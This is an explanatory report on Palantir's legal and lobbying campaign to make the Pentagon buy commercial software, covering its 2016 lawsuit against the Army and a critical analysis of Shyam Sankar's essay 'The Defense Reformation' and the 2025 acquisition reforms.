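# Palantir's campaign to change how the Pentagon buys, and Shyam Sankar's "The Defense Reformation"

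## How the Pentagon buys, and Palantir's 2016 lawsuit against the Army

Palantir Technologies is an American software company, founded in 2003, that sells data and AI software to the US military, intelligence agencies and private businesses. Its programs draw information from many separate databases so that people can search, map and analyze it in one place. One of its military products, the Maven Smart System, helps commanders see a battlefield and decide what to do. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had tens of thousands of users (Sankar 2024, *Statement by Shyam Sankar*).

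Palantir develops software with its own and its investors' money, then sells it at a set price. It therefore benefits when the Pentagon buys finished software instead of paying another company to write something similar from scratch. For years it has campaigned in Congress and in court to get the Pentagon to buy more finished software.

### From requirement to testing

The Pentagon is almost the only American buyer of weapons and military systems. Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony, and in this one the Pentagon's procedures largely determine what companies build.

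The Army acquired its main intelligence software, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), through the ordinary procedure. That procedure starts with a requirement, a document that sets out what the military needs to be able to do. After the fighting in Kuwait and Iraq in the early 1990s, the Pentagon wanted the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to share intelligence, so officials wrote a requirements document for a family of systems that included DCGS-A for the Army.

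Next, each service plans its spending about two years ahead, the Pentagon folds those plans into the president's budget request, and Congress votes on it. A program with its own approved place in the Pentagon's budget plan is called a program of record. Sankar complained to the committee that commercial companies budget by the quarter, and that most young technology firms wither while they wait for funding.

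A program office runs the purchase. Its staff research the market, send companies requests for information, and publish a solicitation, the formal invitation to bid. The winner, called the prime contractor, contracts directly with the government and usually passes parts of the work to subcontractors. People in the industry also use "the primes" to mean the few largest weapons makers. A new product then goes through development and testing before soldiers can rely on it. The Army expected this to take years for the second version of DCGS-A.

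The military services buy most of the equipment that combatant commands use. Each combatant command directs US forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as special operations. Units in the field can file urgent requests that bypass much of the usual buying process, and Sankar doubted that Palantir would have stayed in business without such requests.

Two other routes avoid much of the ordinary process. An other transaction agreement (OTA) is an agreement outside most procurement rules, used mainly for prototypes and the production that follows. In a commercial solutions opening (CSO), an office states a problem and companies propose innovative commercial products to solve it. OTA commitments for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO),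 Congress's auditor, cited in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* (2026). GAO also found that the Pentagon does not systematically track how many prototypes lead to production contracts, so it is hard to know whether OTAs get equipment to units any sooner.

### Who pays for an overrun

A cost-plus contract reimburses the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. A firm-fixed-price contract sets the price in advance, so the supplier bears any overrun. Suppose a company expects to spend $100 million on a job and earn $8 million, but ends up spending $120 million.

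| Contract | Government pays | Supplier spends | Supplier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, with a fixed fee of $8 million | $128 million | $120 million | $8 million profit |
| Firm-fixed-price, at $108 million | $108 million | $120 million | $12 million loss |

The cost-plus supplier earns $8 million whether the job costs $100 million or $120 million, so it has little financial reason to economize, and a longer job keeps its engineers employed at public expense. Palantir (2025) argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that such contractors "get paid more the longer a project takes." This is true of revenue but not always of profit. Federal law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of whatever the supplier spends, so an overrun alone does not raise the fee, though extra work that the government orders during the job can. Some cost-plus contracts also reduce the fee as costs rise.

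The fixed-price supplier has an incentive to keep its costs down. Had the job cost only $80 million, it would have kept $28 million. But it also has reason to quote a high price as insurance, to deliver no more than the contract demands, and to avoid work whose cost nobody can estimate. Because suppliers avoid such work at a fixed price, the government uses cost-plus contracts for things no one has built before. Sankar's objection in "The Defense Reformation" is that the Pentagon uses cost-plus far beyond such cases.

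The two kinds of contract also require different bookkeeping. The government has to be able to check the costs it reimburses, so cost-plus suppliers generally keep their accounts to special federal standards. A company that sells only at fixed prices may have no such accounting system, and this mattered a good deal in Palantir's lawsuit.

### The commercial preference

The rule Palantir relied on comes from the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 (FASA). It obliges agencies to buy commercial products where these can meet the need, "to the maximum extent practicable." An agency must describe its requirement in terms such as the function or performance it wants, so that sellers of existing products have a chance to compete. Before it invites bids on any sizable contract it must research the market, and then use that research to determine whether a commercial product

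- meets the requirement,
- could meet it after modification, or
- could meet it if the agency changed the requirement to a reasonable extent.

The duty extends to subcontracts. Agencies must require their prime contractors to use commercial components where practicable.

The Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) quotes a broad definition of a commercial product. The product must be "of a type" that the general public or private organizations customarily use for non-governmental purposes, and the seller must have sold, leased or licensed it to the public, or offered to. It still qualifies after modifications that are usual in the market, or after minor ones made for the government. Because an offer is enough, a product can qualify before any private customer has bought it.

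Qualifying as a commercial product also exempts the supplier from providing certified cost or pricing data, which the government can normally demand when it negotiates a large contract without competing bids. The supplier certifies that these figures on its costs are accurate, and the government uses them to negotiate a price. The rationale for the exemption is that the market has already tested the price, so a buyer who can see what other customers pay does not need to know what the product cost to make. For software, cost would be an awkward guide to price anyway, since most of the spending comes before the first sale. The market-price argument is much weaker when a product has few other customers, and critics accuse some sellers of abusing the exemption.

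Agencies have often ignored the preference. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) observed that they kept using noncommercial methods to buy products already on the market, and that the paperwork for commercial purchases had multiplied since 1994. Sankar attributed the habit partly to a belief that everything the military uses must be custom-made, partly to shock at the initial price of a finished product, and partly to fear of vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or slow to replace. Executive orders strengthened the preference in 2025, but in 2016 the main remedy for a company that thought an agency had ignored the preference was a bid protest, a formal challenge to how an agency is running a purchase.

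### Palantir against the Army

By 2014 the Army was using the first version of DCGS-A worldwide, but the system's data architecture was more than ten years old and nearly obsolete. The Army began planning a replacement, Increment 2.

Much of the early advice favored buying at least part of the system. In July 2014 MITRE, a nonprofit research organization working for the Army, recommended a hybrid approach of buying commercial cloud services and a ready-made data platform, then adding other applications. A January 2015 Army paper, quoted in the Court of Federal Claims' *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), named Palantir and IBM as examples of a commercial solution for the data infrastructure. In July 2015 Army analysts compared commercial software, government-owned software and a mixture of the two. They scored the mixture highest and thought it would need only minor development.

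The program office's first request for information, in August 2014, sought firms with experience managing similar software development projects. Palantir replied that the Army could buy the core of the system, and proposed a firm fixed price. Its product was Gotham, a data platform that the Marine Corps and other agencies already used. The Army's reviewers judged that Palantir could handle the data management and workflow upgrades, and could partly handle the cyber functions and data fusion (merging reports from different sources).

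On 13 July 2015 the Army nevertheless concluded that Increment 2 "cannot be procured as a commercial product." It listed three functions, including data fusion, as unavailable on the market, but gave no supporting analysis, and it recommended a five-year development effort. The Army issued the solicitation on 23 December 2015. It wanted a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the system, and the first order under the contract would be cost-plus.

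Palantir protested to GAO, which audits agencies and also hears such complaints, and lost in May 2016. On 30 June it sued in the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for bid protests. One day later, six months after the solicitation, the Army issued a formal determination that no commercial product would meet its needs. FASA required the Army to make that determination before the solicitation.

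The government's lawyers argued that Palantir could have bid like any other company but chose not to. Judge Marian Blank Horn called this "somewhat disingenuous." A fixed-price offer of a finished product would have violated the solicitation's terms, which included the federal cost accounting standards. Palantir sold only at fixed prices and had no accounting system that met those standards. Although the Army had not formally barred Palantir, the company could not have submitted a compliant bid for its finished software.

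Judge Horn ruled for Palantir on 3 November 2016. She found that the Army had acted arbitrarily and broken the law by failing to determine whether commercial products could meet its needs. She permanently barred the Army from awarding a contract under the December 2015 solicitation. The Army could award a contract for Increment 2 only after it had "properly and sincerely complied" with the commercial preference.

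The government appealed, arguing that she had invented duties not in the statute. On 7 September 2018 three judges of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, upheld her ruling. They accepted that agencies deserve deference in choosing what to buy, and that no rule makes an agency write down its determination. But they held that a court has to be able to see some reasoning, and the Army had dismissed the whole category in a few unsupported lines despite repeated notice of a possible commercial product.

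The courts ordered the Army to consider commercial products properly before awarding a contract. They did not find that Gotham met the Army's needs or order the Army to buy it, though popular accounts of the case sometimes imply a broader victory. "We are not suggesting that the Army must choose Palantir as the awardee," the Federal Circuit wrote. On this reasoning, the Army would probably have won if it had studied Gotham seriously and rejected it for stated reasons.

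Palantir later won the competition to build the Army's intelligence system, according to a *Washington Post* report of 26 March 2019 cited in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Clement, Hume and Kaplan, 2025).

### Who can sue now

That petition comes from a different dispute, over subcontracts. In January 2021 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and other imagery, hired the contractor CACI to build a data repository and computer-vision software, which picks out objects in images. Percipient.ai sold a commercial computer-vision product but could not supply the repository, so it did not bid. It expected the agency to make sure CACI considered existing products, as FASA requires. CACI developed its own software instead, and Percipient sued in January 2023. Percipient's lead lawyer, Hamish Hume, had represented Palantir in 2016.

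The trial court dismissed the case, a panel of appeal judges revived it in 2024, and the full Federal Circuit then took it up. In *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*, decided on 28 August 2025 by seven votes to four, the court held that only an actual or prospective bidder on the government's own contract may bring a bid protest, which excludes a company that only hoped to be a subcontractor. The majority relied on the fact that Congress had considered letting subcontractors protest, in 1984 and again in the early 1990s, and had left them out both times. Judge Kara Stoll, who wrote the 2018 opinion in Palantir's favor, wrote the dissent, arguing that the ruling in effect ends judicial review of the duties Percipient was trying to enforce.

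The majority answered that a prime contractor could still protest, or that small companies could bid jointly. Neither option is much help to a firm in Percipient's position, because a prime contractor that prefers to develop its own software has no reason to protest that it wasn't required to buy someone else's, and a joint bid requires a partner before the competition begins. The judges left open whether an ordinary federal district court could hear such a case.

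Palantir, which has often worked as a subcontractor itself, filed briefs supporting Percipient in the appeals court and the Supreme Court. The docket of *Percipient.ai, Inc., Petitioner v. United States, et al* (2025) shows that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 12 January 2026, so the ruling stands.

A company that wants a government contract for itself can still do what Palantir did in 2016 and challenge the solicitation before the award. Palantir went back to GAO in May 2026 over the Defense Intelligence Agency's plan to commission a custom AI analysis platform called ASTRA. The agency tried to correct the solicitation, but Palantir renewed its protest on 20 July. Four days later the agency withdrew the solicitation to review its acquisition strategy, so GAO did not have to rule.

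## Sankar's argument in "The Defense Reformation"

Palantir's lawsuit concerned one Army program, but in "The Defense Reformation" Sankar blames the way the Pentagon buys for the decline of the whole American arms industry. He published the essay on 31 October 2024 and attached it three months later to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025). He modeled its 18 theses on Martin Luther's and compares acquisition officials to priests of the church Luther opposed.

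### From lost deterrence to a single buyer

Sankar begins with deterrence, the ability to frighten an enemy out of attacking, which he thinks the United States has lost. Around 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and China militarized the Spratly Islands, and a decade later he counted more than 300 Iranian attacks on American bases.

Sankar argues that an enemy is frightened less by the weapons in storage than by the factories that can replace them. His evidence is Ukraine, where ten weeks of fighting used up ten years of production. America won the Second World War as the best mass producer, and China now holds that position. He writes that American companies cannot make enough ships, submarines, munitions or aircraft, and that a major new weapon takes a decade or two to deliver in large numbers.

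Since the country has spent vast sums on defense, Sankar blames the monopsony rather than a lack of money. He argues that a company with only one possible customer shapes itself around that customer. The Pentagon imposes detailed requirements, complex regulations and five-year plans, and it rewards cost and effort instead of results. Companies that could earn more elsewhere left, and those that stayed came to resemble the bureaucracy they served. Because the government will remain the only American buyer of missiles, Sankar proposes breaking up the monopsony from within by making parts of the government compete with one another.

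### The Last Supper and the Great Schism

The usual story of the decline begins with a dinner, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025). In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the top defense contractors to the Pentagon. The Cold War was over and budgets were falling. Perry reportedly said he expected defense companies to go out of business, as WBUR's *The Last Supper* (2023) recounts. A 1997 *Washington Post* article, quoted by Carril and Duggan in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020), adds that Perry urged the executives to merge their companies.

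Sankar thinks the mergers did less harm than the separation of defense from commercial industry, which he calls the Great Schism. Chrysler once made both cars and missiles, Ford made satellites until 1990, and General Mills, the cereal company, made guidance systems.

Sankar's most striking figure is that defense specialists received 6% of defense spending before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86% now. The data cover only major weapon systems, as his own chart states and as he told senators at the hearing, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense Innovation and Acquisition Reform* (2026). The two percentages also describe different groups of companies. Gregory Allen and Doug Berenson used the same dataset in *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and found that firms with little or no commercial business went from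 6% of major programs in 1989 to 61% in 2024. The 2024 figure reaches 86% only if it includes firms such as Boeing, whose commercial work is all in aerospace, and the 6% leaves those firms out. The comparable increase, from 6% to 61%, is still enormous and supports Sankar's point.

He also writes that defense spending fell by 67%. That figure looks like procurement, the part of the budget that buys equipment. Mehuron (1998) reports in *How Military Procurement Went South* that procurement dropped from $127 billion in 1985 to $44.5 billion in 1997, or 65%. Luddy (1994) calculated in *More Non-Defense Spending in the Defense Budget* that the military budget as a whole fell 35% after inflation between 1985 and 1995. Both declines began years before the dinner.

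The figures for the fall from 51 primes to 5 come from a 2022 Pentagon report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022). CSIS, citing the same report, puts the later number at "fewer than 10." The count depends on what one treats as a company. Sankar's chart of the mergers, for example, lists General Dynamics and three of its divisions separately. The five largest companies received only part of Pentagon contract spending, 21.7% in fiscal 1990 and 31.3% in fiscal 2000, according to Carril and Duggan.

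Budget cuts alone can't explain why commercial firms left the defense business. According to CSIS, defense spending rose by half in the decade after September 2001, yet commercial firms kept leaving. Kodak, for example, sold its spy-satellite optics business in 2004. CSIS blames the expense of complying with government rules, along with modest profits. The number of suppliers also fell during a more recent rise in spending. Bresler, Bresler and Lipa (2026), in *Is the Military Attracting New Companies*, counted 67,797 Pentagon suppliers in fiscal 2015 and 48,035 in 2024, a period in which defense spending grew 68%.

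### What the mergers did to prices

Carril and Duggan provide the best evidence on consolidation itself. They studied 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from 1985 to 2001. They used companies' market shares before four large mergers to predict how much each merger would concentrate each of 97 product markets. A merger did not increase concentration in markets where only one of the merging companies had sold anything. They used this method because a company can come to dominate a market by being better, so simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets would be misleading.

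Carril and Duggan measured concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. Two firms with 10% each contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and after merging they contribute 0.2² = 0.04. They estimate that a merger of this size raised the share of dollars awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points, and the share in cost-plus contracts by 5 points.

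However, they found no significant increase in costs. Their contract data do not record quantities, so they could not compare unit prices. They therefore also looked at major weapons programs, where costs at the merged contractors did not diverge from those elsewhere. They attribute this to the customer's power to stop its suppliers from charging more.

The mergers reduced competition and spread cost-plus contracts, as Sankar would expect, but the monopsony he calls the root of the problem seems to have protected the taxpayer. He offers a partial answer in thesis 1, where he compares the Pentagon to Walmart, which squeezed its suppliers on price and failed to anticipate Amazon. The comparison suggests that a buyer can get low prices for the wrong products. Carril and Duggan did not measure innovation or speed, so their study cannot settle that part of the argument.

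### Making buyers compete

In Thesis 1, Sankar calls for several government offices to work on the same problem, because a program manager with a rival has a reason to move faster and to adopt a finished product instead of commissioning a new one. His model is the missile race of the early Cold War. The Navy's Polaris and the Air Force's Minuteman won, he told the committee, but only after the services had developed Regulus, Jupiter, Thor, Atlas and Titan in some form. He describes what officials today would call duplication as insurance against complacency and surprise.

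Theses 6 and 7 concern how the Pentagon divides its work. In thesis 6, Sankar objects to having one group write requirements and another deliver the equipment. His model is Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built and operated the Navy's nuclear submarines and helped write the safety standards he then enforced. Thesis 7 applies Conway's law, the observation that an organization's products mirror its internal structure. The Pentagon wants to connect sensors and weapons across all the services, but each service equips its own forces and so develops its own system. Sankar would give the job to the Defense Secretary's office or the combatant commands, or have the services compete to supply the commands.

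Thesis 8 would give the combatant commands their own money, so that they depend less on what the services choose to buy. Sankar argues that if the commands controlled even 5% of the budget, program offices would have to treat them as customers. He does not say which budget he means. Five percent of the more than $800 billion that CSIS gives for national security spending in 2024 would exceed $40 billion a year, while 5% of procurement alone would be far less. The idea has a precedent in Special Operations Command, which has had its own acquisition executive. James Geurts, who testified beside Sankar, once held that post. Still, a commander facing a crisis this year may neglect equipment that takes ten years to develop.

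Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the hearing that decentralizing too far could lead to poor coordination, duplication and waste. Sankar writes in his essay that rivalry is "ultimately cheaper," but he doesn't account for what the losing missiles cost. His case is probably strongest for software and small drones, where a second attempt costs little, and weakest for submarines.

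### Contracts and private capital

In Thesis 2, Sankar argues that cost-plus contracting makes the nation "dumber, slower, and poorer." He allows that it may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier but thinks it is wrong for 95% of things.

When Senator Dan Sullivan asked about the economics behind this, Sankar answered in writing that a software company spends heavily on development and spreads the cost over many customers. Suppose it spends $200 million developing a program and sells it to 100 customers for $3 million each. Leaving aside running costs, each customer pays 1.5% of the development cost, and the company keeps $100 million, which it can spend on improvements. If the Pentagon instead commissioned the program on a cost-plus contract with a $15 million fee, it would pay $215 million and the company would keep $15 million. More users would not raise the fee, so the company would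 have little reason to look for them and little money to reinvest.

The saving in this example comes from the other 99 customers. If only the Pentagon wants a product, its maker has to recover the whole development cost from the Pentagon under any kind of contract.

SpaceX is Sankar's main example. He writes that NASA estimated that the company's rocket would cost $4 billion to develop, and that SpaceX developed it for $400 million. He gives no source for either number. Even if both are right, he is comparing a forecast with one company's actual spending, and the gap could reflect the engineers, the design or a poor forecast as well as the contract. His claim that commercial innovation made launches 1,000 times cheaper is weaker, because it relies on a projected price for Starship that his chart marks as an estimate.

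The Pentagon also uses fixed prices more than the essay might suggest. Fixed-price contracts accounted for 72% of contract dollars in Carril and Duggan's data for 1985 to 2001. Cost-plus contracts were more common among the biggest companies. In fiscal 2000, fixed-price contracts made up 48% of the five largest contractors' awards, compared with 69% for all contractors.

Fixing the price in advance has also gone badly, as one of Sankar's own examples shows. In thesis 15 he attacks Total Package Procurement, a policy of Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s. It settled every requirement and every dollar, from research through production, before work began. Sankar names the C-5A transport aircraft as one of its failures. He presents the policy as evidence against planning, but it is just as much evidence against agreeing on a price for an aircraft that nobody has built.

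Thesis 2 leaves room for cost-plus in hard cases, but those cases include many of the most expensive things the Pentagon buys. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary quoted in Defense Daily's *The Limits of Tech Companies in Building the U.S. Arsenal*, lists three that the Trump administration has backed: the F-47 fighter, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile shield. Such programs might be 5% of purchases but a much larger share of spending, and Sankar doesn't say whether he is counting purchases or dollars.

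Thesis 11 would stop the Pentagon from reimbursing contractors for research they choose to do themselves. Sankar argues that companies should risk their own capital because people are more careful with their own money. Palantir has put more than $2 billion into its platform. He adds that Apple did not charge iPhone buyers for its failed self-driving car. In a sense it did, since companies pay for failed projects with earnings from successful ones, but iPhone buyers can switch brands, which limits how much failure Apple can charge them for. Private research money therefore protects the Pentagon only where it has another supplier. Private funding also has a price, because the government now limits profits on the grounds that it carries most of the investment risk. CSIS expects that attracting commercial firms may mean accepting higher margins and giving up some control of intellectual property.

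In thesis 10, Sankar wants the primes to run commercial businesses to share the cost of research and prove that they can compete. His chart shows that five American contractors earned an average of 73% of their 2023 revenue from defense, compared with 27% for five Chinese contractors. Palantir already meets the standard, with roughly half its business commercial. Others would struggle. Sankar himself says Raytheon failed in commercial construction in the 1980s because it managed projects the way it managed defense work. New companies may not close the gap either. Allen told DefenseScoop in *Data highlights US defense industry’s modern separation from the broader economy* that the latest venture-backed firms aim to be the next generation of defense specialists.

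Thesis 12 would judge small-business programs by how many of their companies grow large. The existing programs seem weak at creating lasting suppliers. Bresler and colleagues found that 43% of new entrants leave the defense market within about a year, and that the main small-business research programs never accounted for more than 10.4% of new vendors' entries into the market.

In thesis 13, Sankar calls the commercial preference "the most violated law in the land." He doesn't count the violations, though one by the Army in 2015 has been proven. He accuses government offices, and the nonprofit research centers that advise them, of recreating products that companies already sell. The charge does not fit every adviser, since MITRE, which runs several such centers, told the Army in 2014 to buy a ready-made data platform. Sankar's remedy is again rivalry between offices, reasoning that no manager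 will spend years rebuilding a product that another office can buy today.

### Plans and people

Thesis 3 would let officials move money between projects within two months instead of two years. Thesis 4 would stop rotating officers every two or three years; Sankar's example is Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactors for over thirty. In Thesis 5, Sankar argues that winning is the only requirement, since a requirements document describes a problem that is already out of date. Together these proposals would give a talented person a budget, a long tenure and few instructions.

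Sankar's choice of examples weakens his argument, because people tell stories about Rickover but rarely about stubborn officers who had the same freedom and wasted it. Reed reminded the committee that many of the rules exist because of past failures by the Pentagon or poor behavior by industry. Sankar partly accepts these objections. At Hudson Institute's *Mobilize* (2026), a public conversation about his later book, he said to expect more variance in outcomes, because rules that prevent the worst ones also prevent the best.

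Thesis 17 deals with access to classified information. A company needs a classified contract to get security clearances for its staff, and needs cleared staff to win the contract. Sankar wants officials to meet published deadlines, and would let companies pay for their own secure rooms and networks. Palantir waited twenty years to reach the top-secret network from its own offices, so it has an interest in these changes, but a start-up with no cleared staff would gain more.

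### Production and technology

Sankar argues in thesis 9 that military technology does best when it finds civilian buyers, as GPS and semiconductors did. He contrasts these with drones. American aviation rules prohibited flights beyond the operator's line of sight and export rules restricted sales, and the Chinese company DJI came to lead a market he thinks should have been American. In thesis 18, he proposes teaching soldiers enough programming to know whether a change to their software will take an hour or a year.

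In theses 15 and 16, Sankar responds to officials who fear vendor lock-in and try to prevent it by designing a master architecture, a technical plan that every supplier must follow. He thinks nobody can design one in advance for a hard problem, so he wants the Pentagon to fund several competing programs, require their products to work together from the start, and let the architecture emerge. He would address the remaining risk with contract terms that guarantee continued service and flexibility.

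In thesis 14, Sankar returns to manufacturing. He calls stockpiles "irrelevant" and argues that a weapon on a shelf counts only if the country can make more. During the Second World War, the carmaker Pontiac had no stock of anti-aircraft guns to sell, yet it became the leading manufacturer of one type.

### "Mobilize"

Sankar and his Palantir colleague Madeline Hart expand the essay into a book, *Mobilize* (2026), with chapters titled "Monopsony: The Original Sin" and "The Factory Is the Weapon." The book starts its history much earlier, between the world wars, and blames McNamara's reforms for much of the damage, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Wake-Up Call for a Sleeping Giant*. This complicates the essay's account of the Great Schism. If central planning took hold in the 1960s, commercial firms tolerated it for more than twenty years, because specialists still had only 6% of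 major programs in 1989. The budget cuts must therefore have caused much of the schism.

Sankar used to say that the Pentagon needed no more money, and perhaps less. At the Hudson Institute he said he had been wrong and that a defense budget of $1.5 trillion was roughly right. He said the country built 154 types of airframe in the Second World War and perhaps ten decided the outcome, but nobody knew in advance which ten. This is again his argument for rival programs, but he now admits that they are expensive.

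Sankar now sounds quite different on stockpiles than he did in thesis 14. He told the same audience that the United States might have eight days of weapons for a war with China and needs 800, plus the ability to replace weapons quickly. He attributed the eight-day figure to unnamed estimates and did not explain how he arrived at 800.

Taken literally, a call for 800 days of weapons contradicts the claim that stockpiles are irrelevant, and his example from Ukraine shows why that claim was too strong. Using ten years of production in ten weeks means firing weapons about 52 times as fast as factories make them. No factory can increase production that much immediately, so an army has to rely on its stocks in the meantime. AEI's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (2026) likewise treats finite stockpiles and slow increases in production as parts of one problem.

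Sankar reconciles the two positions by treating munitions as consumables. When the military buys a missile, it would plan to fire it in a test and order another. Factories would never stop, and new companies would get regular chances to bid. On this view, a large stockpile is worth having mainly because filling and refilling it keeps the production lines open. This fits the purpose of thesis 14, if not its wording, but it commits the Pentagon to paying for weapons it intends to use up in peacetime.

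## Palantir's lobbying and the acquisition changes of 2025 and 2026

Six weeks before he published "The Defense Reformation," Sankar gave the House Armed Services Committee a shorter and more practical list of proposals. In his statement of 16 September 2024, he asked Congress to make the Pentagon follow the commercial preference and use cost-plus contracts and built-from-scratch software only as a last resort. He also asked for simpler security accreditation. Officials have to issue an authority to operate before software can run on a government network, and a company often has to seek a new one for each new customer.

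Sankar endorsed five recommendations from a commission set up by Congress, which had recently finished studying the Pentagon's budget process. One concerns the "colors of money," the rules that stop officials from spending research funds on procurement or running costs. Software fits these categories badly, because the same engineers may fix a fault, add a feature and keep the system running in a single week. Another would let the Pentagon move larger sums between programs without asking Congress first.

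Two other requests concerned Palantir's business more directly. Sankar asked Congress to pay for more users of the Maven Smart System. He praised the system at length but did not mention in his statement that Palantir makes it, although committee members presumably knew. He also asked for the combatant commands, which were among Maven's main users, to control 5% of the budget.

When Sankar testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 January 2025, he fitted his case to a plan that its chairman, Roger Wicker, had already published in a white paper, *Restoring Freedom's Forge*, and a bill, the FoRGED Act. Wicker opened the hearing with five aims: cut red tape, use commercial technology, create competitive pressure, let officials decide, and speed up the budget. Sankar's opening remarks covered the same five in the same order. On competition, Wicker had talked about bringing in new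 suppliers, while Sankar also wanted government offices to compete with one another. Later in the hearing, he called this one of his two "core suggestions", along with more authority for the combatant commands.

Wicker kept asking whether each change needed a new law, and often it didn't. Sankar said the Pentagon already had the authority to test rival products side by side, and he said of the preference for commercial products, "Perhaps we should just enforce it." A president and a defense secretary could therefore do much of what he wanted without Congress.

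### What the lobbying reports show

Companies must report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on. Federal law does not count committee testimony or published essays as lobbying, so the most visible parts of Palantir's campaign do not appear in its disclosures.

Palantir spent $1.64 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, $1.23 million in the third and $1.61 million in the fourth, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. It spent $1.98 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 million in the second, which was 27% more than a year earlier. Lockheed Martin, the largest weapons maker, has typically reported more than $10 million a year. Palantir's total for 2025 was about $6 million, but Lockheed's sales are more than ten times Palantir's, so Palantir lobbies heavily for its size.

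The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, counts over $2 million in Palantir lobbying spending through thirteen outside firms in the first half of 2026. The $4.06 million that Palantir itself reported for those months probably includes this money, because a company's own report is supposed to include what it pays outside lobbyists. If so, about half of Palantir's lobbying spending went to outside firms.

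In its lobbying report for the third quarter of 2025, Palantir (2025) listed H.R. 3838, a bill whose title joins the SPEED Act, the House's plan for acquisition reform, to the annual defense authorization bill. The company described its interest as Army intelligence and readiness programs, battlefield awareness, space command and control, and Air Force data analytics, all markets for its software. It gave the same description for the defense spending bill. Palantir therefore lobbied on a bill that contained the reforms, but the report doesn't show whether its lobbyist ever raised them, because these descriptions are brief and leave out what was said in meetings. Another contractor did list "acquisition policy" among its issues that quarter, as congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* shows, so Palantir's omission is weak evidence that its own lobbying was mainly about programs.

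Palantir's outside firms reported lobbying that came closer to the acquisition changes. Alpine Group Partners, which reported $400,000 from the company over four filings, listed defense software procurement among its issues, according to congress.wiki's *Palantir Technologies, Inc*. Another firm's *Lobbying Report* (2025) describes discussions about "the importance of funding for the procurement of software" for the Pentagon. The emphasis is again on money for software, which would help Palantir whether or not the rules changed.

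### Hiring and the Army commission

Palantir has hired veterans of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation* (2025). The report also found people moving between the company and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military operations. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had chaired a House select committee, resigned from Congress in April 2024 and soon joined Palantir to help lead its defense business, according to Defense Daily's *Palantir Hires Former Rep. Mike Gallagher For Defense Business*.

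In 2026 the company turned to Democrats. Shaw (2026), in *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree*, reported that it had taken on the former chief of staff of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and a former Democratic senator, Mark Begich of Alaska. Begich registered to lobby on defense and science, but Legis1 found no particular bill in the registration. In November another former Democratic senator, Jon Tester, disclosed an advisory agreement with Palantir as the party prepared to take control of Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal* (2026). Democrats have attacked Palantir mainly over its work for immigration enforcement, so the company may want these people to protect it from that criticism as much as to help with procurement.

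Campaign money is harder to attribute to Palantir. Sludge's *DCCC Rakes in Millions From Palantir Lobbyists* (2026) reported that people at two of the company's lobbying firms gathered $2.9 million for House Democrats' campaign arm in January 2026, or 38% of its contributions that month. But those firms have many clients, and it is unclear how much of the fundraising was on Palantir's behalf. Palantir paid one of the firms, Invariant, $560,000 in 2025 and was only its third-largest client.

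In June 2025 the Army commissioned Sankar as a lieutenant colonel in the Reserve, alongside technology executives from companies including Meta and OpenAI, in a new advisory unit called Detachment 201. He kept his job at Palantir. The main federal conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for a serving officer to take part in a "particular matter," such as a contract, in which the officer's employer has a financial interest. It generally does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group of companies. Sankar therefore cannot lawfully help the Army choose Palantir's software, but he could probably advise it to buy more commercial technology in general, which is most of what Palantir's campaign calls for.

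### What the administration and Congress changed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted first, in a memo dated 6 March 2025 that made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all of the Pentagon's software development. The pathway was an existing procedure for developing and releasing software in frequent small steps. Officials following it were now to use CSOs and OTAs by default. The law on CSOs at the time required fixed-price contracts and treated whatever the Pentagon bought through them as commercial. For software, the new default therefore went a long way towards meeting Sankar's requests on both cost-plus contracts and commercial buying.

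Palantir was already good at winning CSOs. It received $27 million through them in fiscal 2025, or 40% of the unclassified total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That share is large, but it implies a market of less than $70 million, and the fiscal year began five months before the memo.

President Trump signed two important orders in April. Executive Order 14265, of 9 April, directed the Pentagon to give commercial products "first preference" and to favor OTAs. Performance reviews would reward acquisition staff for considering commercial products first. Large programs more than 15% late or over cost could be canceled.

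Executive Order 14271, of 16 April, applied to the whole government. An official who wants to buy something noncommercial must now send a senior procurement official the market research and price analysis supporting that choice and get a written answer. This closes a gap exposed by Palantir's lawsuit, when no rule required an agency to put its determination in writing.

The order has not ended the practice it targets. A year later, in its protest over the ASTRA platform, Palantir accused the Defense Intelligence Agency of refusing to consider a commercial product, according to a filing obtained for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

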